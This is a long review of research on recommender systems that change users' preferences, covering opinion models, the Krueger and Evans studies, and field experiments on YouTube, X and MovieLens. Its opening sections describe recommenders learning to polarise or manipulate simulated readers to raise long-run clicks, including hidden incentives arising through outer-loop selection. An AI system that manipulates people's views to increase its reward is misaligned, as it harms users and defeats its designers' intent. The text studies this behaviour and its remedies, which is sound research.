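A recommender that maximises only the next click starts with articles in favour of immigration and keeps showing them. One that maximises clicks over 100 articles, and has to choose between these feeds, shows articles against it. This recommender gets fewer clicks at first but is ahead by the nineteenth article, and it turns a mild supporter of immigration into a strong opponent. To do this, it needs a model of how readers respond to articles, either given in advance or learned from other readers.

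Planning can also correct a mistake. Suppose that, with the original weights, a wrong majority has brought the same reader's opinion to −0.30. A short-sighted recommender keeps showing articles against, which now get more clicks. A planner would switch to articles in favour. Within ten articles it would make up the clicks it lost by switching, and after 100 it would be 13.5 clicks ahead of the short-sighted recommender. The articles in favour match the reader's prejudice, but they would also push the reader's opinion well past it, to 0.65.

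### Incentive and side effect

A recommender has an *incentive* to change the user if the change raises the score by which it chooses its actions. If it changes the user without taking this into account, the change is a *side effect*. The two can be told apart by removing the influence on users from the system's calculations and checking whether it acts differently. If the planner's calculations held the reader's opinion at 0.30, it would show articles in favour, so its choice of articles against in the table above depends entirely on the predicted change in opinion.

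The ε-greedy recommender has no such expectation to remove, but it can still move the example reader's opinion from 0.30 to −0.30, so a large change of opinion is not evidence of planning.

Better data and more exploration can reduce a side effect that comes from misreading the user, but they would not remove an incentive to change the user. A planner with a more accurate model of its users would be better at changing them.

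An incentive may also go unnoticed until someone changes the training method. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, tested learning algorithms meant to maximize only immediate reward. In their simplest test, one action gives less reward now but raises the reward available in the next round, so an algorithm that ignores the future should avoid it. Adding an outer loop that compared several learners over a longer period and copied the more successful ones sometimes led the learners to choose that action. In a simulated recommender, strong versions of this outer loop improved performance by changing the users.

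The remedy was to move the learners regularly between environments, so that no learner benefited from the changes it had caused. With this precaution, the algorithms passed the simple tests.

Something similar could happen unintentionally at a company. If engineers compare several short-sighted recommenders over a month and keep the one with the most engagement, they may select one that increases engagement by changing what users want.

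In *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*, Evans and Kasirzadeh (2021) used Q-learning, which explicitly estimates the long-run reward of each action, to train a recommender of political content on simulated users. The recommender consistently learned to polarise the users with its early recommendations and then show them content that matched their new views.

### Penalties on preference shifts

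*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) proposes that, before releasing a recommender, designers train a model on past interactions to predict how it would change users' preferences. They then decide which changes would be acceptable, and train the recommender for engagement while keeping preference changes close to the acceptable ones. One candidate for an acceptable change is the one that would have happened without the system's interference. In simulations, recommenders trained this way avoided manipulative behaviour and still obtained engagement.

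Even a small penalty for moving the reader can change which feed a planner chooses. In the table of one-sided feeds, the feed against immigration has a long-run click-through rate 6.7 percentage points higher than the feed in favour, but it moves the reader by 1.08, compared with 0.35. If the penalty is 0.1 clicks per article for each unit of change, the feed in favour scores better in the long run. That feed still moves the reader away from their prejudice, and preventing this would take a heavier penalty and a more balanced feed.

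It is hard to choose a baseline for judging changes in a user's preferences. A penalty on any change from the user's initial preferences would discourage a system from helping someone learn about a new subject. Comparing the user's preferences with what they would have been without the recommender requires a prediction that nobody can check for an individual user. This comparison also treats the influence of friends, advertisers and other media as natural. Dean and Morgenstern chose the stricter standard of keeping preferences unchanged, partly in response to this line of work.

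A system that ignores its influence on users can also be unsafe. *Harm Mitigation in Recommender Systems under User Preference Dynamics* (Chee, Weinsberg and colleagues, 2024) models a platform that never recommends harmful content. Users who reject its recommendations choose something from the whole internet, where they may find harmful content. If users' tastes are fixed, the platform minimises harm by showing the items most likely to be clicked, because a user who clicks does not go on to choose from the rest of the internet.

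This no longer holds if tastes move towards whatever people choose. Suppose users reject 40% of suggestions and choose something harmful in 10% of those cases, so 4% of suggestions lead to a harmful choice. More attractive recommendations might reduce rejections to 30% but give users a taste for more extreme material, so that they choose something harmful after 20% of rejections. The overall rate would then rise to 6%. A platform that assumed fixed tastes would not expect this rise, even if its objective penalised harm. In experiments that combined real film ratings with simulated behaviour, Chee and colleagues found that policies that accounted for changing tastes did up to 77% better than the alternatives at combining clicks with low harm.

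### Simulated users and deployed systems

The users in all the planning experiments described here are at least partly simulated. The researchers decided how easily these users change their minds, and an algorithm can exploit only the weaknesses the researchers gave them. The simulations are good evidence that certain algorithms will manipulate users if manipulation works, but they provide little evidence of how well it works on people. Measuring that requires field experiments on persuasion.

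It is also unclear how far ahead deployed systems plan. Chee and colleagues, several of whom work at Meta, say that ranking items by score and showing the top few is the method of choice for many production systems. The feed descriptions that X and Meta published in 2026 fit this account, since they list predicted responses to individual posts. Ranking posts this way does not directly account for whether giving up a click today would bring several next month.

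Exceptions include the YouTube recommender described in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019), which was trained by reinforcement learning, a family of methods that can count later rewards as well as immediate ones. But a system that counts rewards only until the end of a viewing session would gain much less from changing someone's politics than one that counts rewards over the next five years. Public descriptions rarely give enough detail to establish how far ahead a system counts rewards, or whether it has learned to increase them by changing its users.

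Companies also judge their recommenders by longer-term results, such as whether people return, and adjust them accordingly. Krueger and colleagues studied this kind of outer loop. A published ranking formula that only predicts the next response is therefore less reassuring than it first appears, because it doesn't show how the company chose the weights.

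## Users who are still learning their own tastes

A listener who has never heard folk music can't tell a recommender whether they like it. They may have a prior belief about how much they would enjoy it, perhaps from a friend's remark or the album covers, but a few songs can correct that belief. In the opinion model, by contrast, the reader's prejudice is an anchor that no article changes.

Users who are still learning their own tastes may click only out of curiosity, so their clicks are less reliable evidence of what they like than clicks from users who already know.

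### A user who accepts anything that might be good

*Learning the Optimal Recommendation from Explorative Users* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2021) models a user who is still learning their own tastes, called an *explorative user*. At each step, the system recommends one of K items, and the user accepts or rejects it. A user who accepts an item learns how much they enjoyed it, but the system observes only the acceptance. An "item" can be a whole category, such as folk music, so accepting it repeatedly can mean trying different songs. Enjoyment of each item varies randomly around a fixed average, with a variance of 1, and the best item has the highest average.

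The user keeps a confidence interval for each item, which is a range that probably contains the item's true average:

average enjoyment so far ± √(2b ln n ÷ times accepted),

where n is the total number of recommendations the user has accepted and b is their willingness to explore. (The full model also includes a factor for the user's changing trust in the system, which the examples here set to 1.) With b = 1, the margin has the same form as the uncertainty bonus in the upper-confidence rule described earlier, but here the user does the calculation.

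The user rejects an item only if its whole interval lies below another item's interval. Suppose a listener with b = 1 has accepted 64 jazz songs, with an average enjoyment of 1.0, and 36 folk songs, with an average of 0.2. The jazz interval runs from 0.62 to 1.38 and the folk interval from −0.31 to 0.71. The intervals overlap, so the listener still accepts folk songs, despite having enjoyed them much less. If the folk average were 0, its interval would end at 0.51 and the listener would reject the next folk song.

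### The two-phase algorithm

Early rejections are unreliable. Suppose the listener's first jazz song is worth 1.5 to them and their first folk song is worth −1.0. The intervals are 0.32 to 2.68 for jazz and −2.18 to 0.18 for folk, so the listener rejects folk after a single bad song. If they accept another jazz song worth 1.5, the intervals become 0.45 to 2.55 for jazz and −2.48 to 0.48 for folk, which overlap, so the listener would accept folk again. The folk interval widens even though the listener has heard no new folk song, because they demand more certainty as their total experience grows.

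The algorithm therefore gives the user experience first and acts on rejections only later. In the first phase, the system does the following:

1. Recommend each item in turn, over and over, dropping an item when the user rejects it, until none are left.
2. Restore the full list. Recommend one item repeatedly until the user rejects it, then move on to the next. When the user has rejected every item once, restore the list and repeat.
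3. End the phase once the user has accepted (2K ÷ δ)^(1/b) recommendations, where δ is the acceptable risk of naming the wrong item. With 20 items, b = 1 and δ = 5%, this quota is 800.

The first phase moves on after a rejection because a rejected recommendation gives the user no experience. In the second phase, the system eliminates items:

1. Recommend the remaining item with the fewest acceptances, since the user knows least about it.
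2. If the user rejects it, drop it permanently.
3. Repeat until one item is left, and name it as the best.

### Why rejections tell the system more than acceptances

A user who accepts a folk song may like folk best, may like it slightly less than their favourite genre, or may have barely tried it. An experienced user rejects the song only if they have found something clearly better. Because an acceptance is consistent with all three possibilities, a system can have a very high acceptance rate and learn little about what the user prefers.

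Yao and colleagues compared the two-phase method with three others on simulated users, with 20 items and δ = 5%. Track-and-Stop, described earlier, treats each acceptance as a reward. So does EXP3, a bandit method for cases where responses don't follow fixed probabilities. The equal-showings method recommends all items equally often. EXP3 and equal showings ran for as long as the two-phase method did on average, then returned the item with the most acceptances.

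| Method | Recommendations | Share rejected | Found the best item |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-phase | 2,421 | 1.5% | 100% |
| Track-and-Stop | 3,161 | 4.4% | 96.5% |
| EXP3 | 2,421 | 12.3% | 57.7% |
| Equal showings | 2,421 | 40.4% | 42.9% |

Under EXP3, users accepted 88% of recommendations, yet the item they accepted most often was the best one only 58% of the time. If users' first impression of the best item was poor, EXP3 tended to concentrate on comparing worse ones. The two-phase method had an even higher acceptance rate, with only about 36 rejections, but 19 of them came late enough to eliminate the 19 losing items reliably.

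These simulated users followed exactly the rule the two-phase method assumes. In another test, users answered at random 10% of the time, and the method dropped an item only after about 12 rejections. It still found the best item 97.4% of the time, using 3,062 recommendations.

*Deviation-Based Learning* (2021) reaches a similar conclusion for a recommender that serves a series of users. Once the recommender knows people's preferences moderately well, users tend to follow it blindly, even where it is wrong, so it learns nothing from their choices. The expected number of users it needs before it can improve grows exponentially with the quality of its current knowledge. Each user loses little, but the total loss grows as more users arrive. If the recommender can send three different messages instead of two, the total stays below a fixed limit however many users arrive.

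### How the number of recommendations grows with certainty

For b = 1, Yao and colleagues prove that their method needs on the order of 1/δ recommendations to keep the probability of error at or below δ. Standard best-item identification, where the system sees the rewards, needs only on the order of log(1/δ).

| Acceptable risk δ | 1/δ | ln(1/δ) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 3.0 |
| 0.01 | 100 | 4.6 |

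These figures omit constants that depend on the number of items and how close they are in quality, so they are not numbers of recommendations. Cutting the risk from 5% to 1% multiplies the first quantity by five and the second by only about 1.5. In simulations with 100 items, halving δ from 1% to 0.5% raised the number of recommendations from 20,344 to 40,246.

The difference arises because the system must rely on the user's own standard of proof. After the user has accepted n recommendations, the chance that an item's true average lies beyond a given end of its interval is at most about 1/n. Each of the K − 1 eliminations relies on two intervals, so the total risk is at most about 2(K − 1) ÷ n. This bound falls to δ once the user has accepted about 2(K − 1) ÷ δ recommendations, which is almost exactly the quota for the first phase.

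Recommending a rejected item again immediately doesn't help, because the user has learned nothing new and will give the same answer. If the system could observe how much the user enjoyed each item, it could set a stricter standard of its own, and the risk would fall exponentially with more data.

No other method can do much better. Yao and colleagues construct two possible users with different favourites. With probability at least 2δ, the two give identical answers until they have accepted enough recommendations, so the system can't tell them apart before then.

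### Willingness to explore

For other values of b, the number of recommendations grows like 1 ÷ δ^(1/b). With δ = 1%, this expression is 10 for an adventurous user with b = 2 and about 316 for a cautious one with b = 0.8. The adventurous user's intervals are wider and therefore wrong less often, so the first phase can be shorter, but wide intervals take longer to separate, which lengthens the second phase. The table gives the average number of recommendations in simulations with 20 items.

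| Willingness to explore b | δ = 10% | δ = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 2,070 | 29,895 |
| 1 | 2,113 | 4,017 |
| 2 | 4,752 | 4,854 |

Finding the best item takes longer for adventurous users when a rough answer is enough, but far longer for cautious users when the answer must be nearly certain. Much of the cautious user's total of 29,895 recommendations is a safety margin. With a smaller quota for the first phase, the method found the best item 99.9% of the time after an average of 1,651 recommendations.

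### Prior knowledge as a matrix

In the models so far, trying one item teaches the user nothing about the others. *Learning from a Learning User for Optimal Recommendations* (Yao, Li and colleagues, 2022) removes this limitation. Each item is a list of features, and its value to the user is a weighted sum of them, but the user doesn't yet know the weights. The system shows two items at a time and sees only which one the user picks.

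A matrix called V₀ represents the user's prior knowledge. It can be read as a tally of what the user tried before joining the service. Suppose films have two features, comedy and documentary, and a new member has seen 100 pure comedies and one pure documentary. V₀ then has 100 and 1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and the member's uncertainty about a film is proportional to

√(comedy² ÷ 100 + documentary² ÷ 1).

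The uncertainty is 0.1 for a pure comedy and 1 for a pure documentary. After 24 more documentaries, the second entry rises from 1 to 25 and the uncertainty about documentaries falls to 0.2. In a general matrix, eigenvalues take the place of the entries 100 and 1. A small eigenvalue marks a combination of features about which the user's answers are unreliable.

Asking more often doesn't average out this kind of error. If the only documentary the member has watched was dull, they may keep choosing comedies, even when the system offers the documentary they would like best. They then never get the experience that would correct their estimate, so they turn the film down again next time.

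The algorithm that Yao and colleagues propose tracks all the tastes consistent with the user's choices so far, and chooses a pair of items whose comparison would rule out many of them. If the user has enough relevant experience to give a reliable answer, the system shows them that pair. Otherwise it first shows them items of the kind they know least about. After a set number of rounds, it recommends whatever it estimates is best.

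This method's cumulative regret over T rounds grows no faster than roughly T^(½ + γ), where γ measures how slowly the user learns. Making T 100 times as large multiplies this bound by 10 if γ is 0 and by about 25 if γ is 0.2. The factor approaches 100 as γ approaches ½, the value at which the user's estimates never converge to the truth.

In simulations with five features, regret was lowest for users who began with an entry of 100 for every feature. Replacing some of these entries with 1 made the system explore more but added little regret. An older method did much worse with such uneven knowledge because it does nothing to familiarize users with what they don't know.

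### Users who won't try the item

An explorative user is willing to try unfamiliar items, but many people avoid them. Aridor, Gonçalves and Sikdar (2019), in *Deconstructing the Filter Bubble*, simulate users who learn about an item from similar ones and may be averse to risk. Suppose a user scores each film by its expected value minus half its variance. An unfamiliar film with an expected value of 0 and a variance of 1 scores −0.5. The user has just seen a slightly disappointing film, worth −0.2 to them, and its sequel's value has a correlation of 0.5 with the first film's. The sequel then has an expected value of −0.1 and a variance of 0.75, so it scores −0.475 and the user picks it over the unfamiliar film.

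In this model, users' choices narrow over time even without a recommender. Recommendations give users information about unfamiliar items, which widens each user's choices but makes different users' choices more alike.

*Recommender Systems as Mechanisms for Social Learning* (Che and Hörner, 2017) considers a harder case, in which nobody is willing to try a new film unless they learn something good about it. A good film is worth 1 to a viewer and a bad one 0. Watching takes time worth 0.5, and viewers believe that 40% of such films are good. Some of them have to watch anyway if the recommender is to tell later viewers which films are good. But if it recommends every film, a recommendation carries no information. Viewers still expect a value of 0.4, which is less than their time is worth, so they ignore the recommendation.

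The recommender can solve this problem by mixing exploratory recommendations with well-founded ones. Suppose 400 of 1,000 films are good, and the recommender's own research identifies a tenth of the good ones, or 40, before release. It recommends those 40 to everyone and each of the other 960 to one viewer in six. On average, a viewer then receives 40 well-founded recommendations and 160 exploratory ones, and 60 of the exploratory ones are for good films. Since 100 of the 200 recommended films are good, a recommended film is worth 0.5 on average, just enough to justify watching it.

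In general, the largest share of viewers who will follow exploratory recommendations is

(1 − c)·r·p ÷ (c(1 − r·p) − p(1 − r)),

where p is the prior chance that the film is good, c is the cost of watching, and r is the chance that research identifies a good film. In the example, this is 0.02 ÷ 0.12, or one in six. The first viewers break even on average, while later viewers hear about 100 good films instead of 40.

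In the full model, time runs continuously and news arrives gradually. Just after a film's release, the recommender can make hardly any exploratory recommendations, because viewers know it has had no time to learn anything. As time passes, a recommendation more plausibly reflects good news, so the recommender can explore more. It stops exploring if there has been no good news for so long that the film is probably bad.

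This policy depends on the recommender's own research or on fans who will watch the film regardless. Without either, no recommendation is credible and exploration never starts. If some users are naive enough to follow every recommendation, the best policy begins by recommending the film to everybody. Sceptical users ignore the recommendation, but the naive ones watch and provide the first evidence.

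The policy depends on viewers not knowing which recommendations are exploratory. Che and Hörner also assume that the recommender acts in its users' interests and can commit to a limit on exploration. A site paid by the click would have an incentive to send exploratory recommendations to more than one viewer in six, and viewers who suspected this would stop following its recommendations.

### Two kinds of firm prior

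In the opinion model, a user's firm prior belief made the recommender's task easier. The recommender was trying to learn that belief, so the belief couldn't be wrong, and a firm belief gave it a stable target.

A prior about an item can be wrong, and the more firmly it is held, the harder it is to correct. Suppose jazz is worth 0.5 to a listener, who expects folk songs to be worth 0.2 when they would average 0.8. If the prior counts for as much as 3 songs, the listener needs to hear more than 3 typical folk songs before folk looks better than jazz, and if it counts for as much as 30, they need more than 30. But a listener who always picks what looks best won't play any folk songs, and so never gets the evidence that would correct the prior.

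A recommender that counts clicks would record the same lack of interest in folk from this listener as from someone who had tried it and disliked it. Aridor and colleagues therefore argue that platforms should collect data on what users expect from items they haven't tried. Platforms could then judge a recommendation by how much better off it leaves users than their own choice would have. The MovieLens prompts described earlier ask for this kind of information, but few members respond.

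### What users learn when the algorithm chooses

A recommender can learn a great deal about a user's tastes while the user learns little about them. Rafieian and Zuo, in *Personalization, Algorithmic Dependence, and Learning*, compare two kinds of user who start with the same uncertain beliefs about their own tastes and update those beliefs after each item. One chooses alone, and the other always follows a personalised recommender.

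Relying on the recommender is rational in their model. Users can see some features of a film in advance, such as its genre, but discover others, such as a surprise ending, only by watching. Even someone who knows their own tastes perfectly will therefore lose an average of g per choice compared with picking the best film, or gT over T choices. The recommender can infer the hidden features from other people's ratings, and its regret (the total loss compared with picking the best film each time) grows no faster than √T. If g is above zero, users lose less by following the recommender over a long enough period.

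Rafieian and Zuo tested this with film ratings from MovieLens. They selected 400 people who had each rated more than 420 films and set aside 20 of each person's films. They measured how far each method's choice from those 20 fell short of the person's highest-rated film. The recommender did better than a simulated user choosing alone, even one who already knew their own tastes in 51 visible features. It helped people with moderately unusual tastes most. Average ratings already served mainstream viewers well, and other people's ratings were less useful for viewers with very unusual tastes.

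However, users who followed the recommender learned less about their own preferences. The researchers measured this with *counterfactual regret*, which is how much worse a user's choice would be than the best film if the recommender were switched off for that one choice. It was consistently higher for users who had always followed recommendations than for users who had always chosen alone.

Turning the recommender off for a random 30% of choices nearly removed this disadvantage. Users could then choose alone about as well as those who had never had a recommender, and they kept most of the benefit of personalisation.

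The study uses real ratings but simulates how users learn their tastes. The researchers decided how users updated their beliefs, and the simulated users could watch only films that the real people had rated. The results give good reason to think that better recommendations can leave people knowing less about their own tastes, but measuring how much less would take field experiments.

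## What experiments show about recommendations and beliefs

The opinion model represents readers as equations, so it matters in practice only if recommendations noticeably change what real people think and if people differ in how firmly they hold their prior beliefs. Researchers have tested the first condition many times, with mixed results, but have much less evidence on the second.

### Ratings that pull other ratings towards them

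Many sites display a predicted rating next to each item. Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues (2013), in *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?*, ran three laboratory experiments on how such predictions affect people's own ratings. In two of them, people rated a television programme immediately after watching it, and their ratings moved towards the number the system had displayed, an effect known as *anchoring*. Cosley and colleagues had seen the same effect in 2003. They found that a displayed prediction could raise or lower the rating people gave to a film they had already seen, according to Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2021) in *The Value of Recommender Systems*.

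Anchoring makes a recommender look more accurate than it is. Suppose a viewer would have given a programme 3 stars, but the system displays a prediction of 4.5 and the viewer gives it 3.5. The measured error is 1 star instead of 1.5, and the system then trains on a rating that is half a star too high.

It is less clear whether anchoring changes what people like. A viewer who can't decide whether a decent programme deserves 3 stars or 4 may simply copy the system's rating. *Reducing Recommender Systems Biases* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2019), a later paper on ways to display ratings with less bias, notes that recommendations also influence economic behaviour, so the effect is not limited to ratings. But a rating given straight after a programme can't show whether the viewer's taste is any different a week later.

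### Recommended films on MovieLens

A recommendation can lead someone to watch a film by reminding them it exists or by making them expect to enjoy it. Aridor, Gonçalves and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, separated these two effects in a field experiment on MovieLens. The experiment lasted about six months in 2021, and the main analysis covers 1,006 users.

For each user, the researchers took the 750 unwatched films with the highest predicted ratings and divided them into groups of three with similar predictions. They randomly assigned one film in each group to a control set, one to an exposure set and one to a recommendation set. Films in the exposure set could appear only in a survey, which asked users how much they expected to like a film and how sure they were. Films in the recommendation set could appear in the survey and also among the eight "top picks"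 on the homepage. Control films appeared in neither the survey nor the top picks.

In groups where the site had shown at least one of the films, users watched 1.2% of the control films, 1.4% of those in the exposure set and 3.2% of those in the recommendation set. Being reminded of a film therefore made little difference, while a recommendation more than doubled the chance that the user watched it.

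The effect on beliefs was much smaller. On average, a recommendation didn't make users more certain about a film or bring their expected rating closer to the site's prediction. But for users who had been the most uncertain, the estimates imply that a recommendation narrowed the gap between their expected rating and the site's prediction by about 0.055 stars on a five-star scale. This may be an underestimate, because the second survey left out films that users had watched in the meantime, and recommendations may have been most persuasive for those films.

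The lack of an average effect doesn't contradict the anchoring results. Aridor and colleagues point out that their users were judging films they had not seen. Their survey also didn't show users the site's prediction, so they had no number to anchor on.

Recommendations also raised the chance that a user opened a film's details page by 4.5 percentage points, from a baseline of 1.2%. Users who opened the page were less uncertain about the film afterwards, but they had chosen to look, so the page may not fully explain the difference. A newer version of the paper, *The Informational Role of Online Recommendations* (2026), concludes that the information in a recommendation matters more than its effect as a reminder, particularly for less experienced consumers.

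These results are most relevant to the models of users who are still learning their tastes. They are weaker evidence for the opinion model, because expecting to enjoy a film is different from holding a position on immigration.

What people watch can change without their tastes changing. Aridor, Chou and colleagues (2026), in *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*, analysed a 60-day experiment on more than 8.5 million Netflix subscribers in early 2025. One group kept an old version of the recommender while the other received every improvement. The improvements increased total viewing and moved some of it from the most popular titles to moderately popular ones. The researchers explain this with a model in which each subscriber's tastes stay fixed and the recommender gets better at finding titles that suit them. The experiment recorded only what people played, so it can't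 show whether their tastes changed.

### Slanted recommendations on a copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2025) measured viewing choices and political attitudes. They built a video site that looked like YouTube, filled it with real YouTube videos and recommendations, and ran four experiments with a total of 8,883 people in the United States. The first experiment was about gun control and the others were about the minimum wage.

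In the first three experiments, each person started with an assigned video and then chose up to four more. After each video, the site offered four recommendations. For some people, two of these took the same side as the video they had just watched and two took the other side. For everyone else, the split was three to one. People with clear liberal or conservative views always started with a video from their own side. The average session lasted 23 minutes.

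The slanted recommendations changed what people watched. The share of liberal videos chosen rose by 6 percentage points among liberals and fell by 12 among conservatives. Their attitudes barely changed. On a scale from 0 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), the few significant effects were 0.03 and 0.05, both in the third experiment.

The opinion model can help to interpret this result. If each video counts as one article, the equation predicts that after four chosen videos the two groups' attitudes should differ by

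γ × (1 + β + β² + β³) × difference in the share of videos chosen.

The table uses β = 0.70 and the differences of 6 and 12 percentage points.

| Influence weight γ | Predicted effect, liberals | Predicted effect, conservatives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.008 | 0.015 |
| 0.15 | 0.023 | 0.046 |
| 0.25 | 0.038 | 0.076 |

The experiments could reliably detect effects of about 0.02 to 0.04, depending on the study. If viewers were as persuadable as the reader with γ = 0.25, the effect on conservatives should have been easy to see. If γ were 0.05, the researchers would probably have missed it. The example reader's value of 0.15 is close to the limit of what the experiments could detect. The results therefore suggest that viewers were not very persuadable on these two issues, but they don't show that recommendations have no influence. The comparison is rough because a survey index may not correspond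 exactly to an opinion in the model.

The first video had a clearer effect than the slant of the recommendations. Among moderates who then got slanted recommendations, those who started with a conservative video ended up slightly more conservative than those who started with a liberal one. This difference was not detectable among moderates who got balanced recommendations.

In the fourth experiment, people watched a fixed sequence of videos that all took one side. For some people the videos became more and more extreme, while for others they stayed at the same level. This increase made no detectable difference, but which side the videos took again had a modest effect on moderates.

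Liu and colleagues stress that they can't rule out effects from months or years of viewing, or effects on a small group of susceptible people. They also describe a longer experiment by Haroon and colleagues on more than 2,000 frequent YouTube users, in which nudges led people to watch more balanced news but had no detectable effect on their attitudes.

### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, used a browser extension to reorder the feeds of X users during the 2024 US election campaign. A language model identified political posts that expressed hostility to the other party, support for undemocratic practices or related attitudes. One experiment moved these posts far down the feed, and another added more of them. Each had a control group whose feed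 stayed the same. The study had three days of normal use followed by seven days of reordering, and 1,256 people completed it.

Participants rated their feelings towards the other party from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Those who saw fewer hostile posts were 2.11 degrees warmer than their control group, and those who saw more were 2.48 degrees colder. The researchers say each difference is about as large as three years of the long-term trend in American attitudes. Both estimates are uncertain, with 95% confidence intervals that run from almost zero to more than 4 degrees. Most participants hadn't noticed any change in their feeds, so they probably weren't just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

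In the opinion model, a recommender that distorts a reader's opinion less also gets fewer clicks. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement in either direction, but people who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15% of posts, compared with 4.96% in the control group, so there may have been a loss that the study was too small to confirm. The model's trade-off applies to a recommender that chooses posts by their click record, whereas Piccardi and colleagues chose them by their content.

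### Switching X's algorithm on and off

In the summer of 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned 4,965 active US users of X to the platform's own algorithmic feed or to a chronological feed of posts from accounts the users followed. The experiment, reported in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026), lasted about seven weeks.

About 1,200 of these people had been using the chronological feed. Among them, switching to the algorithm moved views on policy and current events 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. If views follow a bell curve, that would move someone from the middle past about 5% of other people. Engagement rose by 0.14 standard deviations. The switch had no detectable effect on party allegiance or on hostility between the parties. Philine Widmer, one of the researchers, told PsyPost that the effects on political opinions are small by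 the usual conventions but appeared after just seven weeks.

Switching off the algorithmic feed had no significant effect on the political views of the roughly 3,760 people who had started on it. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election also replaced algorithmic feeds with chronological ones and found no effect on political attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues offer an explanation for this asymmetry. The algorithm showed people more posts by political activists and fewer by news organisations. People new to it began to follow conservative activists, and anyone who follows an account keeps seeing its posts in a chronological feed. Switching the algorithm off therefore doesn't remove the accounts it led people to follow. The explanation isn't certain, because people who choose a chronological feed may differ from others in ways the researchers couldn't measure.

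In the opinion model, a distortion fades within a few articles once one-sided recommendations stop. The lack of change after the algorithm was switched off doesn't necessarily contradict this, because the one-sided content may never have stopped. In the feeds the researchers recorded, the share of conservative posts didn't fall significantly when the algorithm was off. The trial therefore can't distinguish people whose views have permanently changed from people who are still seeing the same kind of posts.

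It does give some evidence of a feedback loop, because the algorithm affected whom people followed, which in turn affected what they saw. Rossi and colleagues' loop runs through clicks instead, and none of these experiments follows that whole loop, from a change of opinion to different clicks and then to different recommendations.

### Why the political results differ

| Experiment | Length | Comparison | Effect on attitudes |
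|---|---|---|---|
| Copy of YouTube | 23 minutes | Slanted or balanced recommendations | Little or none |
| Reordered X feed | 7 days | More or fewer hostile posts, or no change | About 2 degrees out of 100 |
| X algorithm switched on | 7 weeks | Chronological feed | 0.12 standard deviations on policy, none on partisanship |
| X algorithm switched off | 7 weeks | Algorithmic feed | None detected |

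Length of exposure is one difference between these experiments, but it can't be the only one, because those in the last two rows lasted equally long. Liu and colleagues also note that many experiments have changed attitudes with videos of about a minute. Those experiments usually make people watch a particular message, while a recommender only changes the choices on offer. Attitudes moved much further in the two-week Romanian study of one-sided health articles than in either X experiment.

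The size of the change in the feed matters too. Reordering removed about 91% of hostile posts from what people saw, and it changed their feelings towards the other party. Switching on X's algorithm raised the conservative share of political posts by only 2.5 percentage points, and it didn't change those feelings. People's views on a current news story may also be easier to change than their party allegiance, which Gauthier and colleagues suggest is too rigid to change much in a few weeks.

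Opposite shifts can also cancel out in an average, as in the population model by Lanzetti and colleagues. The shift on X showed up in the average because the algorithm favoured conservative posts for both Democrats and everyone else. Liu and colleagues avoided the problem by analysing liberals, moderates and conservatives separately.

### Who changes their mind

In the MovieLens results, recommendations had more effect on beliefs that users held with less certainty. This is the best evidence here that the strength of a prior belief matters. The results don't show that some people are generally firmer in their beliefs than others, because the same user can be sure about one film and unsure about another.

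The political experiments didn't measure how firmly people held their views, but they did compare groups. Piccardi and colleagues found no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Liu and colleagues found no differences by age, education, interest in politics or use of YouTube.

On X, the change in views seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats hardly moved, although Gauthier and colleagues caution that their sample is too small to test this reliably. If the pattern is real, it conflicts with the opinion equation. With γ = 0.15, an article at +1 moves a reader whose opinion and prejudice are both −0.60 by 0.24, but a reader for whom both are 0.60 by only 0.06. The equation therefore predicts that conservative posts would affect Democrats most, particularly as the conservative share of political posts rose more in Democrats' feeds (from 5.4% to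 9.3%) than in other people's (from 52.4% to 54.2%). The result fits better with the model by Grünter and colleagues, in which people discount messages far from their own beliefs.

### Whether the system found the right preference

An experiment can show that recommendations change what people watch or think without showing that the system inferred their preferences incorrectly. To detect a wrong majority like the one in the opinion model, researchers would have to record what people preferred before the recommendations began and compare it with what the system later inferred. None of these experiments made that comparison. The Twitter study by Milli and colleagues compared an engagement ranking with users' stated wishes, but only at one point in time.

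The question is easier to study with products, because researchers can judge whether people end up with something that suits them. In a large online experiment by Bohren, Hakimov and Santos-Pinto (2025), ratings helped people choose when everyone agreed on which product was better. When tastes differed, ordinary ratings didn't help, but filtered ratings and algorithmic recommendations did. Recommenders can therefore lead people to products that suit them, but the experiment doesn't show whether they change people's opinions.

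### Estimating the prior and influence weights

*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that researchers have validated the Friedkin–Johnsen model of opinion change on small and medium-sized groups. *Countering Election Sway* (2025) reports that Friedkin and Bullo called it the only such model tested in a consistent series of experiments on people.

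That support doesn't establish values for α, β and γ. A weight fitted to people in a group wouldn't measure how much a headline influences a reader. None of the recommender experiments described here estimates the three weights or how much they vary between people. The weights in Rossi and colleagues' examples are illustrations, and we don't know whether a typical reader is closer to α = 0.05 or α = 0.25.

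In principle, the weights are easy to find. Suppose researchers ask a reader's opinion before the first article and then show only articles in favour. If the first answer is the prejudice o₀, the opinion after one article is o₁ and the long-run opinion is o∞, the opinion equation gives

γ = (o₁ − o₀) ÷ (1 − o₀)

α = γ × (1 − o∞) ÷ (o∞ − o₀).

For the example reader, the three opinions are 0.30, 0.405 and 0.65, which give γ = 0.15 and α = 0.15. The memory weight β is the remaining 0.70.

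In practice, people's answers are too imprecise for this. If each answer had a typical random error of 0.1, the estimate of γ from one reader would have a typical error of about 0.2, which is larger than γ. With 1,000 readers, the average weight would be accurate to within about 0.01. But most of the variation between individual estimates would be noise, and the opinion model requires the real variation between readers.

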